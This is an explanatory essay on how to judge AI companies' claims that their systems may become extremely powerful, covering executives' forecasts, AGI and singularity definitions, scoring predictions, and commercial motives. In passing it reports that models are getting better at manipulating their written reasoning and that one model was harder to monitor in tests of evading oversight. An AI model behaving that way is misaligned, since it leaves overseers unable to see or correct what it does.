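# How to interpret AI developers' claims that their systems may become extremely powerful

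## What AI developers say about the power of their systems

Several companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) say publicly that their systems may soon exceed human ability in most fields. Some of their leaders add that this could lead to catastrophe, even human extinction. Few industries talk about their own products this way. Outsiders may find these claims hard to judge because the people who know the systems best are also selling them.

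### The companies and their vocabulary

A developer is a company that trains its own large AI models. The best known are OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, led by chief executive Sam Altman; Anthropic, the maker of Claude, led by Dario Amodei; Google DeepMind, led by Demis Hassabis; Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, led by Mark Zuckerberg; and xAI, which Elon Musk founded and is now part of his rocket company SpaceX. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time.

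Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. There is no agreed test for either, and the companies define them differently. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei uses "powerful AI" to mean roughly a model "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields" that can also do anything a remote worker can do through a computer. Altman called AGI "not a super-useful term" in 2025, according to Glenn Lockwood, who keeps a dated list of AI predictions. But in *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), lists a "personal AGI" for everyone as one of the company's three aims.

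The word "powerful" is equally ambiguous. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman calls ChatGPT in some sense "more powerful than any human who has ever lived". His reason is that hundreds of millions of people rely on it every day. A telephone network is powerful in the same way, so it is a mistake to read the line as a claim about intelligence.

Deciding whether a model counts as AGI also settles less about its effects than one might hope. Pachocki points out that an AI can be very useful or very dangerous without matching every human ability; it "just needs to surpass enough of them". Conversely, as OpenAI remarked in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), daily life mostly carried on as before when computers passed the popular version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to converse well enough to pass for a human.

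Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster. Forecasts of superintelligence within a few years tend to rely on it. In Altman's version, AI lets researchers do a decade's work in a year or a month, so progress speeds up. Zuckerberg imagines a self-improving system in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay he signed in August 2026. The system works on its own efficiency and learns to get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt of computing power, a gain that might frighten a competitor.

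If one lab holds a share *s* of the world's computing power and alone gains that factor of 100, its effective total is 100*s*, compared with 1 − *s* for everyone else. The lab therefore has more than all the others combined once *s* passes 1/101, or about 1 percent. This scenario requires the gain to stay inside one lab for a while. Zuckerberg writes elsewhere in the essay that AI companies absorb each other's innovations within months, which makes the scenario less plausible unless the loop runs so fast that a few months are enough.

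As of December 2026, frontier models operate computers, work alongside people and other AIs, and carry out research projects. In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude. The problem, which concerns prime numbers, is 167 years old (Lichtenberg, *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*, 2026). Frontier systems have also found critical security flaws in the internet's core infrastructure. Dean Ball, who works on long-range questions at OpenAI, writes in *The Silent Consensus* (2026) that some people call that wave of disclosures "Black October". AI now speeds up work at AI companies, as Kahn reported of OpenAI in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026). Developers still describe fully automated AI research as a future development. In *AI #195* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks superintelligent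 AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue, but might not.

### What their leaders have said

In February 2015, most of a year before OpenAI was founded, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, declared in its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Heads of leading labs signed the statement, including Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent scientists in the field. IT Brew (2023) put the number of signatories at more than 350. Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta and had shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign.

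The 22-word statement is about as plain as a corporate warning gets, but it has little detail. It gives no date, probability or account of how extinction would happen. It also doesn't ask anyone to stop anything, whereas an earlier open letter had asked for a pause in AI development. Altman had criticised that letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause", but the new statement had hardly more nuance, as Fortune (2023) observed. The signatures are therefore decent evidence that these executives would put their names to extinction as a serious possibility, but not evidence of what any of them would give up to prevent it.

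Two years later, Altman's tone was more optimistic. *The Gentle Singularity* opens with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the edge of a black hole, beyond which nothing can escape, and "takeoff" is AI jargon for the period when AI progress starts to feed on itself. Fortune (2025) reported that people argued hotly about the claim on social media. The rest of the essay is more modest. Altman writes that existing tools help people build better AI systems, concedes that this differs from a system rewriting its own code with no human involved, and calls it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement".

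Musk's July 2026 forecast was reported in two versions. Ingham (2026) reported the one in the title of *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years*. According to *Elon Musk* (2026), an account of his interview with *The Economist* in the Hungarian newspaper Népszava, he said AI would exceed the total intelligence of humanity in about the same time. This second claim is much stronger, because several billion people with institutions and a head start would still be a serious obstacle to a machine smarter than any one of them, but not much of one to a machine smarter than all of them together. The stronger version also appears in *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a summary of the interview by a forum user called SmokingJoe, though this is a weak source.

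Zuckerberg told investors in January 2026 to expect "a big year for delivering personal superintelligence", and in his August essay he promised that people would be able to use superintelligence "in the next few years". In the same essay, he said he found it surprising that so much of the talk from AI companies is "filled with doom", and that he could not understand why anyone who expects AI to make most of humanity irrelevant would rush to build it.

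Pachocki, whose essay came out less than a month later, on 6 September 2026, is the kind of person Zuckerberg had in mind. He writes that OpenAI's internal results give him a "strong expectation" that the current pace could continue into recursive self-improvement. He expects the next few years to bring jumps in capability at least as large as those since 2023, and he calls for "extreme caution". His main worry is alignment, which means getting an AI to try to do the right thing by human standards. He thinks no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

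Outsiders cannot inspect the internal results, but part of the essay is more specific than a general warning and less flattering to the company. OpenAI's main bet for checking on its models has been to read the reasoning they write out before answering. Pachocki reports that the company's evaluations show this method becoming less reliable, partly because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and partly because they can now do more without writing it out.

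On 22 November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, posted an essay on X announcing that "superintelligence is arriving". He wrote that the models would clearly be intelligent enough to automate all of AI research, and that the remaining obstacles were know-how, "plumbing, and experimentation". He found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", or over a superintelligence "1000x smarter" than people in every field (quoted in Giella, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, 2026).

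Wang was reacting to Alpöge's announcement, which came from a rival company, so his evidence was at least more public than Pachocki's. But a proof in number theory is far from showing superiority in every field. His warning also included the condition "fully unconstrained", which a headline could easily omit. He attacked the "lazy thinking" of people in the industry who treat superintelligence as inevitable. After the backlash, he insisted that "this path is not inevitable" and pointed to Meta's decision to hold back its Muse model for months, as Lichtenberg reported. Meanwhile, Meta expected to spend $135 billion to $145 billion on capital projects in 2026, mostly for AI.

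### Where the executives disagree

Many technology executives have dismissed the danger. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but the next month the company's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told *Wired* that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". Later that year Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told *The New Yorker* that AI was "no different than how microwaves work". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018, and Zuckerberg, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, answered "more hysterical".

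Some of these quotations are out of date. In June 2026 Nadella was still complaining to *The Wall Street Journal* that too much talk of doom makes it harder to win over the public, according to *Microsoft CEO wants people to shut up about AI being bad* (Bellamy, 2026). By September he was saying that superintelligence must help humanity and stay under human control, as *Microsoft CEO says superintelligence must remain 'under human control'* (Compton, 2026) reports. In November he called himself "AGI-pilled", slang for being convinced that AGI is important, though he meant its effect on the economy. *Satya Nadella Says He's AGI-Pilled Now* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes his argument that a single dominant model could turn itself into any kind of company and could even "take over the government". Nadella fears monopoly rather than extinction, but it would now be misleading to cite him as someone who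 thinks AGI is far off.

By late 2026, the executives were arguing less about whether very capable AI was coming and more about where the danger lies. Zuckerberg and Pachocki, for example, both expect enormous gains within a few years but propose different safeguards. Zuckerberg worries that superintelligence will be concentrated in a few hands. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he argues, that person would win in court even when in the wrong, but if everybody had one, justice would improve. He wants to give superintelligence to everyone and let people's agents check one another. Pachocki wants binding safety standards, voluntary slowdowns and international coordination.

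Much depends on whether each agent serves its owner. Zuckerberg argues that people will not hand their affairs to agents they distrust, so if billions of people use them, developers will have solved alignment in the sense that matters. But popularity is evidence only about the behaviour that users see, and Pachocki's essay gives good reasons why that is not enough, though he is not replying to Zuckerberg. An AI can behave well in the situations it met during training and fail in new ones, and it has to keep human values whether or not it believes anyone is watching.

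Zuckerberg and Pachocki both cite competition as their reason for pursuing recursive self-improvement, though both have reservations about the race. Zuckerberg writes that any lab that does not devote substantial computing power to self-improvement will fall behind. Pachocki says OpenAI steers its research towards it because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier, but he adds that a great acceleration may well be the wrong choice for researchers as a group.

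The same person will often promise abundance and warn of disaster. Musk did both in the *Economist* interview, if SmokingJoe's account is right, predicting an "age of amazing abundance" and doubting that humans would still be in control in ten years. Altman wrote in 2015 of the greatest threat to humanity, but said in November 2023 that he did not think we were all going to go extinct. Pachocki ends a frightening essay with hopes for new therapies and material plenty. These hopes and warnings are compatible, because a technology strong enough to cure most diseases would probably be strong enough to do terrible harm, and someone who believes AI will be that strong has reason to say both. But together they fit almost any outcome, so it is hard to show that the speaker was wrong.

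Outsiders therefore have to ask whether the claim about capability is credible, given who is making it and what others can check. If it is, they still have to decide whether a claim about the future justifies alarm now about products people already use. They also have to consider how such claims from the people building the technology affect public debate, whether or not the claims are true. Wang's post drew more than 8 million views in half a day. Jon Favreau, once Barack Obama's chief speechwriter, wanted elected officials to do everything they could to stop the labs, and the conservative broadcaster Megyn Kelly asked how many more warnings it would take.

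## Forecasts, warnings, goals and reports: what kind of claim is made

A capability claim is a developer's statement about what its systems can do now or may be able to do later. Readers can better judge such a claim if they first identify what the speaker has committed to. Executives mix forecasts, warnings, goals and advertising in a single interview, and these differ in what would make them false, who could find out, and when.

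### Six kinds of statement

Dated forecasts are the easiest claims to hold someone to. In June 2025 Altman wrote that 2026 "will likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights" (quoted in Fortune). The forecast fails if 2026 ends without such a system, and experts in the relevant field can judge whether an insight is new. "Likely" allows for a miss, but a forecaster whose "likely" events rarely happened would soon lose credibility. This forecast probably came true with the mathematical proofs that AI systems produced in the autumn of 2026.

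Altman wrote only that 2027 "may see" the arrival of robots that can do real-world tasks. This states a possibility, so nothing that happens in 2027 can make it false. The wording is also vague. Factory robots have done real-world tasks for decades, so Altman presumably meant something more general, but readers have to guess what.

Amodei's essay of January 2026 warns that superhuman AI will do civilization-level damage "absent smart, speedy intervention", as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarised it. A conditional warning like this is false only if nobody intervenes and the damage doesn't come. If people do intervene and all goes well, the warning may have been right or may have been unnecessary, and nobody can rerun history to find out. Programmers spent years repairing the year-2000 computer bug, little broke, and people still argue about how much of the work was needed. Historians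 would have to judge the warning, and they would first need to agree on what counted as intervention. A warning's premises are easier to check. If one premise is that AI is getting harder to monitor, for instance, researchers can measure that today.

A company goal is a statement about intentions. In October 2025 OpenAI said it was on track to build an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028, according to Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*. An interviewer in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype* gives the second deadline as March 2028. The announcement would be false if OpenAI were not really trying, but missing the goal would not make it false. OpenAI's spending and hiring are some evidence of whether it is trying. The dates let readers check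 the company's judgement, although OpenAI also decides what counts as intern-level. People who repeat the goal can easily turn it into a forecast, changing "OpenAI aims to automate research by 2028" to "AI will automate research by 2028".

Reports about existing models differ from the other kinds of claim because the evidence already exists. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could "navigate across web pages often at superhuman speed" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). Customers can test this by timing the model against a person doing the same task.

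Even a true report can mislead. Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a model explores unfamiliar environments and must work out the goal without instructions, using software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gives its score with the benchmark's standard software as 62.7 percent; Forlini gives 66 percent, in a story that Fortune updated the next day to explain the conditions. The standard score is still far above the 7.8 percent of OpenAI's previous best model, but someone who saw only the 99.9 percent figure would think the benchmark had been solved.

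Customers also cannot check some reports about existing models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says that AI models have progressed to "writing most of the code at major AI companies", but the records that would confirm or refute this belong to the companies.

Developers also make sales claims. Friar, in *The Work Now Within Reach*, an article for OpenAI, calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". There is no agreed scale for intelligence or alignment, so nobody can show that the claim is false. Lawyers call such praise puffery, meaning that it is too vague for a buyer to rely on. In the same sentence, Friar also calls Astra state of the art in software engineering and several other named fields, which a competitor could disprove with a better score.

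The claim "most aligned" is especially hard to check here. OpenAI acknowledged at the launch that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A model can be better behaved and also harder to monitor, but people know less about the behaviour of a model they can't monitor as well.

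### What "may" leaves out

Taken literally, "AI may become extremely powerful" means that the probability is above zero. If a year passes and it hasn't happened, the probability for that year could still have been 1 percent, 50 percent or 99 percent. Only certainty is ruled out, so the claim hasn't been refuted. If the speaker gave no date, there is also no set time at which to check it.

To refute the claim that AI may become extremely powerful, someone would have to show that such AI is impossible. Philosophers such as John Searle and Colin McGinn tried something like this. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), they held that intelligence comes only from biology. But even if they are right about what counts as intelligence, a machine without it might still write software or break into a bank.

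A claim that something may happen can be worth making, because even a small chance of a terrible outcome may matter a lot. But "may" could mean one in ten or one in a billion, and people would respond to those differently. A speaker who wants others to act on the claim should therefore give a probability, a date and a test that other people can run.

Few statements include a probability, a deadline and a test of whether the prediction came true. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) reports that in 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2028. That forecast is unusually specific, but it lacks a test of whether AGI has arrived. Pachocki recalls realising in 2023 that people would see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves in our lifetime". He doesn't hedge this with "may", but the deadline is so loose that most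 of the decisions the claim bears on will have been made before it passes.

Statements about the present contain similar hedges. OpenAI rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity under its own safety policy. Forlini says this means the model can find and exploit unknown security flaws without human oversight "under the right conditions", while Axios says it "can potentially" do so. A success rate on a described set of targets would be more useful than either phrase.

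### AGI and the singularity

A date and a probability don't help much if the speaker can decide afterwards what the words meant. At the Astra launch, Brockman said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", which is a claim about whether a feeling is reasonable. The Next Web reported a much simpler claim in its headline, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). The headline had some basis, since Brockman also said that he personally thought "we're there". But in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he was vague about which model had reached AGI: "maybe it was the previous model, maybe it's Astra, maybe it's the next model".

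OpenAI has used several meanings of AGI. Forlini writes that it once defined AGI as a system that does economically valuable work at least as well as humans. The Next Web gives its definition as systems that are generally smarter than humans. Belsunces Gonçalves cites reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had also set a financial benchmark of at least $100 billion in profits, which can be checked but is a strange measure of intelligence. According to Windows Central, Altman told a podcast that "we never defined that". In 2026 Brockman said that AGI no longer triggered any contract terms and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this as a sign that AGI had become a marketing term.

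The arrival dates vary accordingly. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford said in 2023 that AGI had arrived, because language models could already do things nobody had directly trained them to do. In TechRadar's *We crossed that about 3 months ago*, the investor Marc Andreessen said that the models of 2026 had reached AGI. Nvidia's Huang, who had compared AI to a microwave oven in 2023, said after Astra's release that "AGI has arrived". But two pioneers of AGI research are unconvinced. Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn from far less data, and Ben Goertzel said that Astra only did faster what he could do himself.

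Depending on how AGI is defined, a forecast of "AGI by 2027" either came true years ago or is still open, and the forecaster can choose the definition later. Sceptics can also change the definition, so they can say "This isn't real AGI" whatever a system achieves. Musser notes that the field used to redraw the boundary between human and machine after each advance, as it did with chess and Go, so that machines never crossed it.

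AGI Society points out that neither Huang nor Brockman named a definition, test or threshold, and that no test is generally accepted. Two people can still agree on a test in advance, so that neither can change it later without the other noticing. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI companies, and Miles Brundage did this by choosing ten very different tasks and saying that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality.

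The word "singularity" is used even more loosely. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, reported that Altman said in July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity," and that Musk posted much the same thing. Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complained that, as far as he knew, none of the leaders using the word had defined it. Journalists gave their own definitions: Quiroz-Gutierrez explained it as AI surpassing humans, and Zahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, as AI being able to improve itself.

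Marcus sensibly tests the possible meanings of "singularity" one at a time. If it means technology growing beyond human control, it hasn't come, because people can still switch the systems off. If it means humans merging with machines through brain implants, it plainly hasn't come. If it means the machine that the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965, which far surpasses every human in all intellectual activities, Marcus finds the idea that it has come "laughable". He counts "no more than two" of the ten tasks from the Brundage bet as done.

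That count is from the summer of 2026, before Astra and the autumn's mathematical proofs, so it needs redoing. Even a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not by itself meet Good's definition. Marcus also mentions companies rehiring staff they had expected AI to replace, but that doesn't test any of these definitions.

Altman's own version, the "gentle" singularity, is harder to test. It begins while people are still in control and daily life seems normal, so, as Quiroz-Gutierrez observes, each new capability could count as another sign of it. An uneventful year would also be consistent with it. Hassabis says that we are "standing in the foothills of the singularity", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). Marcus calls this "safer", and it is, at least for Hassabis, because nobody can check whether we have reached the foothills. The historian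 Henry Adams took more of a risk in 1909 by giving a date. Fisher and Severini report that he expected technological progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

### Rewriting a claim so that it can be scored

In a discussion on the blog Astral Codex Ten, someone defined AGI as AI able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs and put the chance of it by 2027 at 25 percent. This is far more specific than most executives' forecasts. But when a participant started to negotiate a bet on a related claim, that AI would replace half of knowledge-work positions by 2030, those involved still had to define "knowledge work" and decide whether jobs that didn't exist yet would count.

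Take the vague claim "AI may soon become extremely powerful in the workplace". With made-up numbers, a version that someone could score might be:

> There is a 60 percent chance that by 31 December 2028 a model on public sale will complete at least 80 of 100 office projects to a standard the clients accept. An independent body will draw the projects at random from paid work that companies commissioned during 2028. The clients will not know whether a person or a machine did the work.

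The Brier score, a common method, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The 60 percent forecaster gets (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if the model passes and 0.6² = 0.36 if it fails. A sceptic who said 10 percent gets 0.81 if it passes and 0.01 if it fails. Someone who always says 50 percent gets 0.25 either way, a useful baseline. One result is weak evidence of either forecaster's skill, since both allowed for both outcomes, but an average over thirty forecasts would be much stronger evidence. A claim that something "may" happen can't be scored this way because it doesn't give a probability.

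The rewritten claim is much narrower than the original. A harmless model could pass this test, and a model that fails it could still be very good at breaking into computers, so a developer worried mainly about cyberattacks should write a test for them.

### Predictions that help to make themselves true

Some scholars argue that such predictions are also performative, meaning that they change the future they describe. For example, a rumour that a bank is about to fail can make customers withdraw their money and so cause the failure.

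Fisher and Severini find the same mechanism in an argument that the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge made in 1993. Vinge thought superintelligence would be so valuable that people would do whatever it took to build it first. So if enough companies and governments believe AGI is coming, each has a reason to race the others, and the race makes AGI more likely. Fisher and Severini conclude that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. This fits Pachocki's reason for pursuing recursive self-improvement, which is that he sees no other way to stay at the frontier.

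They also object to the word "inevitable", which Amodei used in January for humanity's coming "rite of passage". They argue that expecting AGI soon depends on three beliefs: that non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, that the historical process stays much the same over long periods, and that technology will keep progressing exponentially. AGI is inevitable only if all three are certain. Someone who is 90 percent sure of each, and treats them as independent, should be only about 73 percent sure of all three (0.9³ ≈ 0.73). That is high, but it leaves room for other people's choices to matter. Wang similarly attacked the industry's "lazy thinking" about inevitability.

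Belsunces Gonçalves describes AGI as "deep hype", a promise so large, distant and vague that nobody can verify it now. This keeps investors and governments interested for much longer than ordinary hype would. Vagueness helps because the promoters of a "general" technology, unlike those of one with a narrow purpose, can always point to another use if it fails at the first. He adds that fear and hope both make AGI seem urgent and make the companies look like its natural guardians.

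This plausibly explains why the claims attract money, but it is a weaker case against their truth. Belsunces Gonçalves writes at one point that AGI's feasibility is controversial and at another that AGI "is not technically feasible", but he gives no argument for moving from the first claim to the second. He also describes AGI as an "ever-receding" horizon, but the dates he collects recede little over fourteen years. In 2011 Legg gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2028. In 2024 Amodei said powerful AI could come as early as 2026, and in 2025 Hassabis expected AGI to begin in 2030.

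A prediction can serve a purpose and still be true. Moore's law began in 1965 as a forecast that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling. Chipmakers benefited from the forecast, turned it into a schedule and invested to keep up with it, and the doubling continued for decades. Belief in the forecast attracted money and engineers, but they still had to make chips that worked. Similarly, confidence in AI can attract money for a data centre, but it has no effect on whether a proof is valid.

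A warning is meant to prevent the outcome it describes. If Amodei persuades governments to intervene and the damage he warned of never comes, his warning will have succeeded, but critics will be able to cite the lack of damage as evidence that he exaggerated.

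## Whether commercial interest discredits the claim

AI companies gain when people believe that AI will soon be extremely powerful. Investors pay more for their shares, customers worry about falling behind, and politicians listen to them. Many critics therefore treat the claim as marketing. They argue that a company in this position would call its technology extremely powerful whether or not it was, and that the claim is therefore no evidence of the technology's power.

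AI companies benefit from claiming that their systems may become extremely powerful, which gives them a reason to exaggerate. But the claim is still evidence unless they would be just as likely to make it if it were false. That is a strong assumption, and critics rarely defend it.

### How a warning can sell a product

Warning that a product might kill everyone seems a strange way to sell it. Kayser-Bril (2026) points out in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that even the nuclear industry never tried this. Reactor companies always played down either the chance of a disaster or its size.

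The difference is probably that the ability to melt down doesn't make a reactor more useful, whereas an AI that could break into a bank's computers is likely to be good at writing software too. A developer that warns about its AI's hacking ability can therefore also be advertising its programming ability.

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna think that predictions of doom and paradise are the same sales pitch. In the KQED podcast interview *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Bender called doom "another kind of AI hype". She argued that optimists and pessimists both say AI is imminent and inevitable, and disagree only about how it will turn out.

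In *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna especially criticize "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability that AI wipes out humanity. When Senator Chuck Schumer asked the guests at a 2023 forum for theirs, the answers ranged from 0 to 90 percent. Bender and Hanna say these figures come from fantasy rather than data and let powerful people pose as saviours while ignoring those whom automated systems already hurt. They cite Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in front of his young daughters because a facial recognition system had matched his photograph to footage of another man.

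A spread from 0 to 90 percent is good evidence that nobody knows how to measure the risk, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. Bender and Hanna's view of the technology has aged badly. Bender told KQED in 2025 that it "doesn't do what it's being sold to do", and she mocked "citations to the future", her name for excusing today's faults by pointing to what later versions will do. A year later, some of the predicted progress had happened, in the form of mathematical proofs. Their complaint about Williams doesn't depend on how capable language models are, because officers mistreated him by trusting a bad match and arresting him.

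Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". In *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, Belshaw quotes Vinsel's complaint that some critics take startups' press releases and "cover them with hellscapes". Belshaw's example is the "mind-control ray", the writer Cory Doctorow's name for Meta's supposed power to make people buy things. Investors give Meta money because they believe it has this power, so critics who warn the public about it are repeating the claim that attracts investors.

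Vinsel was writing about journalists and academics, who don't work for the companies they write about. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast episode with Vinsel, applied the idea to warnings of human extinction from AI, where the same executives often both promote the technology and warn of catastrophe. In either case, "criti-hype" is a good reason to check a claim before being frightened by it, but fear is reasonable if the claim holds up.

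### How much a predictable claim is worth

If 100 of 1,000 AI companies were close to building something extremely powerful, someone who knew only this would give each company a 10 percent chance of being close. Suppose 95 of those 100 companies announced that they were close. If 60 percent of the other 900 announced it too, there would be 540 false claims, and 95 of the 635 claims, or about 15 percent, would be true. If only 5 percent of the other 900 announced it, there would be 45 false claims, and 95 of the 140 claims, or about 68 percent, would be true.

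The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the original odds (here 1 to 9) by this ratio gives the new odds.

| Chance that a company makes the claim when it is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief after hearing the claim | Belief after silence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 60% | 1.6 | 15% | 1.4% |
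| 5% | 19 | 68% | 0.6% |

Critics who say that the claim is no evidence are assuming the top row. The 60 percent row seems closer to the truth for a chief executive on a podcast, although the figure is made up. Using 40 percent instead gives a result of 21 percent, and using 80 percent gives 12 percent. These are all small changes, so the critics are nearly right about ordinary promotional talk.

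If no AI company said that its systems might become extremely powerful, sceptics would rightly take the silence as evidence for their view. The fact that companies do say it must therefore be at least some evidence against that view.

Claims from different AI executives aren't independent evidence, since the executives sell similar products to the same investors. If the motive that makes one of them exaggerate makes all of them exaggerate, five claims provide about as much evidence as one. If the five claims were independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.6, they would raise belief from 10 percent to a little over 50 percent.

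### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker can make without expense or penalty and that the listener cannot check. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that when the speaker is known to have an interest in misleading the listener, how much the listener can learn from cheap talk depends on how large that interest is.

Suppose an AI system's power is a number from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and the company always wants the public to believe a number 10 points too high. If the public believed exact figures, the company would add 10 to each, so the public can't trust them. But the public can still trust the company to say "low" below 30 and "high" above it. The public will then guess the middle of each range, 15 for "low" and 65 for "high". A company whose system is at exactly 30 wants the public to guess 40, which is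 halfway between 15 and 65, so both words suit it equally well. Below 30, "low" brings the public's guess closer to what the company wants, and above 30, "high" does.

So a speaker with something to gain can sometimes be believed about roughly how things stand, though not about the details. If the company wants to add 25 points or more, its words carry no information. People who dismiss the claims as marketing are in effect saying that AI companies want to add well over 25 points.

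Claiming that its systems may become extremely powerful may serve a developer's commercial interest when it talks to investors. But a public warning also reaches regulators, insurers and people who might sue, and the company wants them all to think its product is safe. Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that Bernie Sanders announced a bill to pause AI development in September 2026, saying that "the very people building this technology admit" the danger. A company that only wanted to impress investors would have to accept political responses like this as a side effect.

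A costly signal is an act or statement that would be expensive for someone who did not believe what it conveys. A ten-year guarantee on a car is one, because a company that made bad cars would go broke honouring it. Warnings about AI have so far cost developers fairly little. The warnings may eventually lead to regulation, but the companies that issued them in 2023 have grown enormously since.

Statements against interest are more useful. Courts sometimes accept second-hand testimony if the words would have damaged the person who said them, because people seldom lie in ways that hurt themselves. It can be hard to tell what damages an AI company, though. "Our model could shut down a power grid" is alarming, but it also makes the model sound impressive. Pachocki's admission that OpenAI's main method of monitoring is getting less reliable has no such appeal, so it deserves more weight than his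 prediction of great jumps in capability.

Even a very costly signal shows only that the speaker is sincere. Reaching 68 percent also requires the speaker to be well informed, because sincere people who are often wrong make many false claims.

The people who most want the public to take the risk of extinction from AI seriously would rather not discuss executives' motives. The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues for halting the race to superintelligence. A page on its website, *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, answers its title with "No." It argues that whether talking about danger is profitable has no effect on whether the danger is real, and that people have to study the technology to find out.

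This is correct, and it's good advice for anyone able to follow it. But most people can't assess an argument about how machines will behave once they are smarter than humans, so they have to decide whom to trust, and motives matter to that decision. The page is more persuasive when it cites people who have no AI products to sell. Its writers say they told Altman and Musk, before OpenAI existed, that founding it was a foolish idea. In 2023 Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, put the chance that AI kills everyone at about 15 percent and described this as optimistic. Khan is a lawyer, so her estimate shows only that the worry had spread well beyond the people who profit from it.

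### Whether the companies want regulation that shuts out rivals

Altman told a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that the government should license the most capable AI models. Critics suspected regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. A licence costs roughly the same for everyone who needs one, so a company with billions of dollars can easily afford it, while a small competitor may have to give up. A large company could therefore benefit from frightening politicians into requiring licences.

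Altman's testimony to Congress seems to count against this theory. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that he did not mention the threat to humanity's existence that he had written about in 2015. The concerns he listed were privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and the economy. The next year, OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing for the largest models. Companies that wanted heavy rules as a barrier to small rivals should have supported it.

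Kayser-Bril accuses the companies of nearly the opposite: talking about future catastrophe to avoid regulation now. In early 2023, European politicians were negotiating a law about documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes. That September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the industry leaders' warning about extinction and moments later praised the voluntary rules that large AI companies had drawn up in the United States. Within months, Kayser-Bril writes, she was pushing to weaken much of the law.

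This fits the companies' behaviour better, but the evidence for it is mostly that one event followed another. Von der Leyen could have had other reasons for wanting a weaker law, such as fear of falling behind the United States. Kayser-Bril doubts there was a secret plan and thinks executives more likely noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it. That is believable, but people also keep telling a useful story when it is true.

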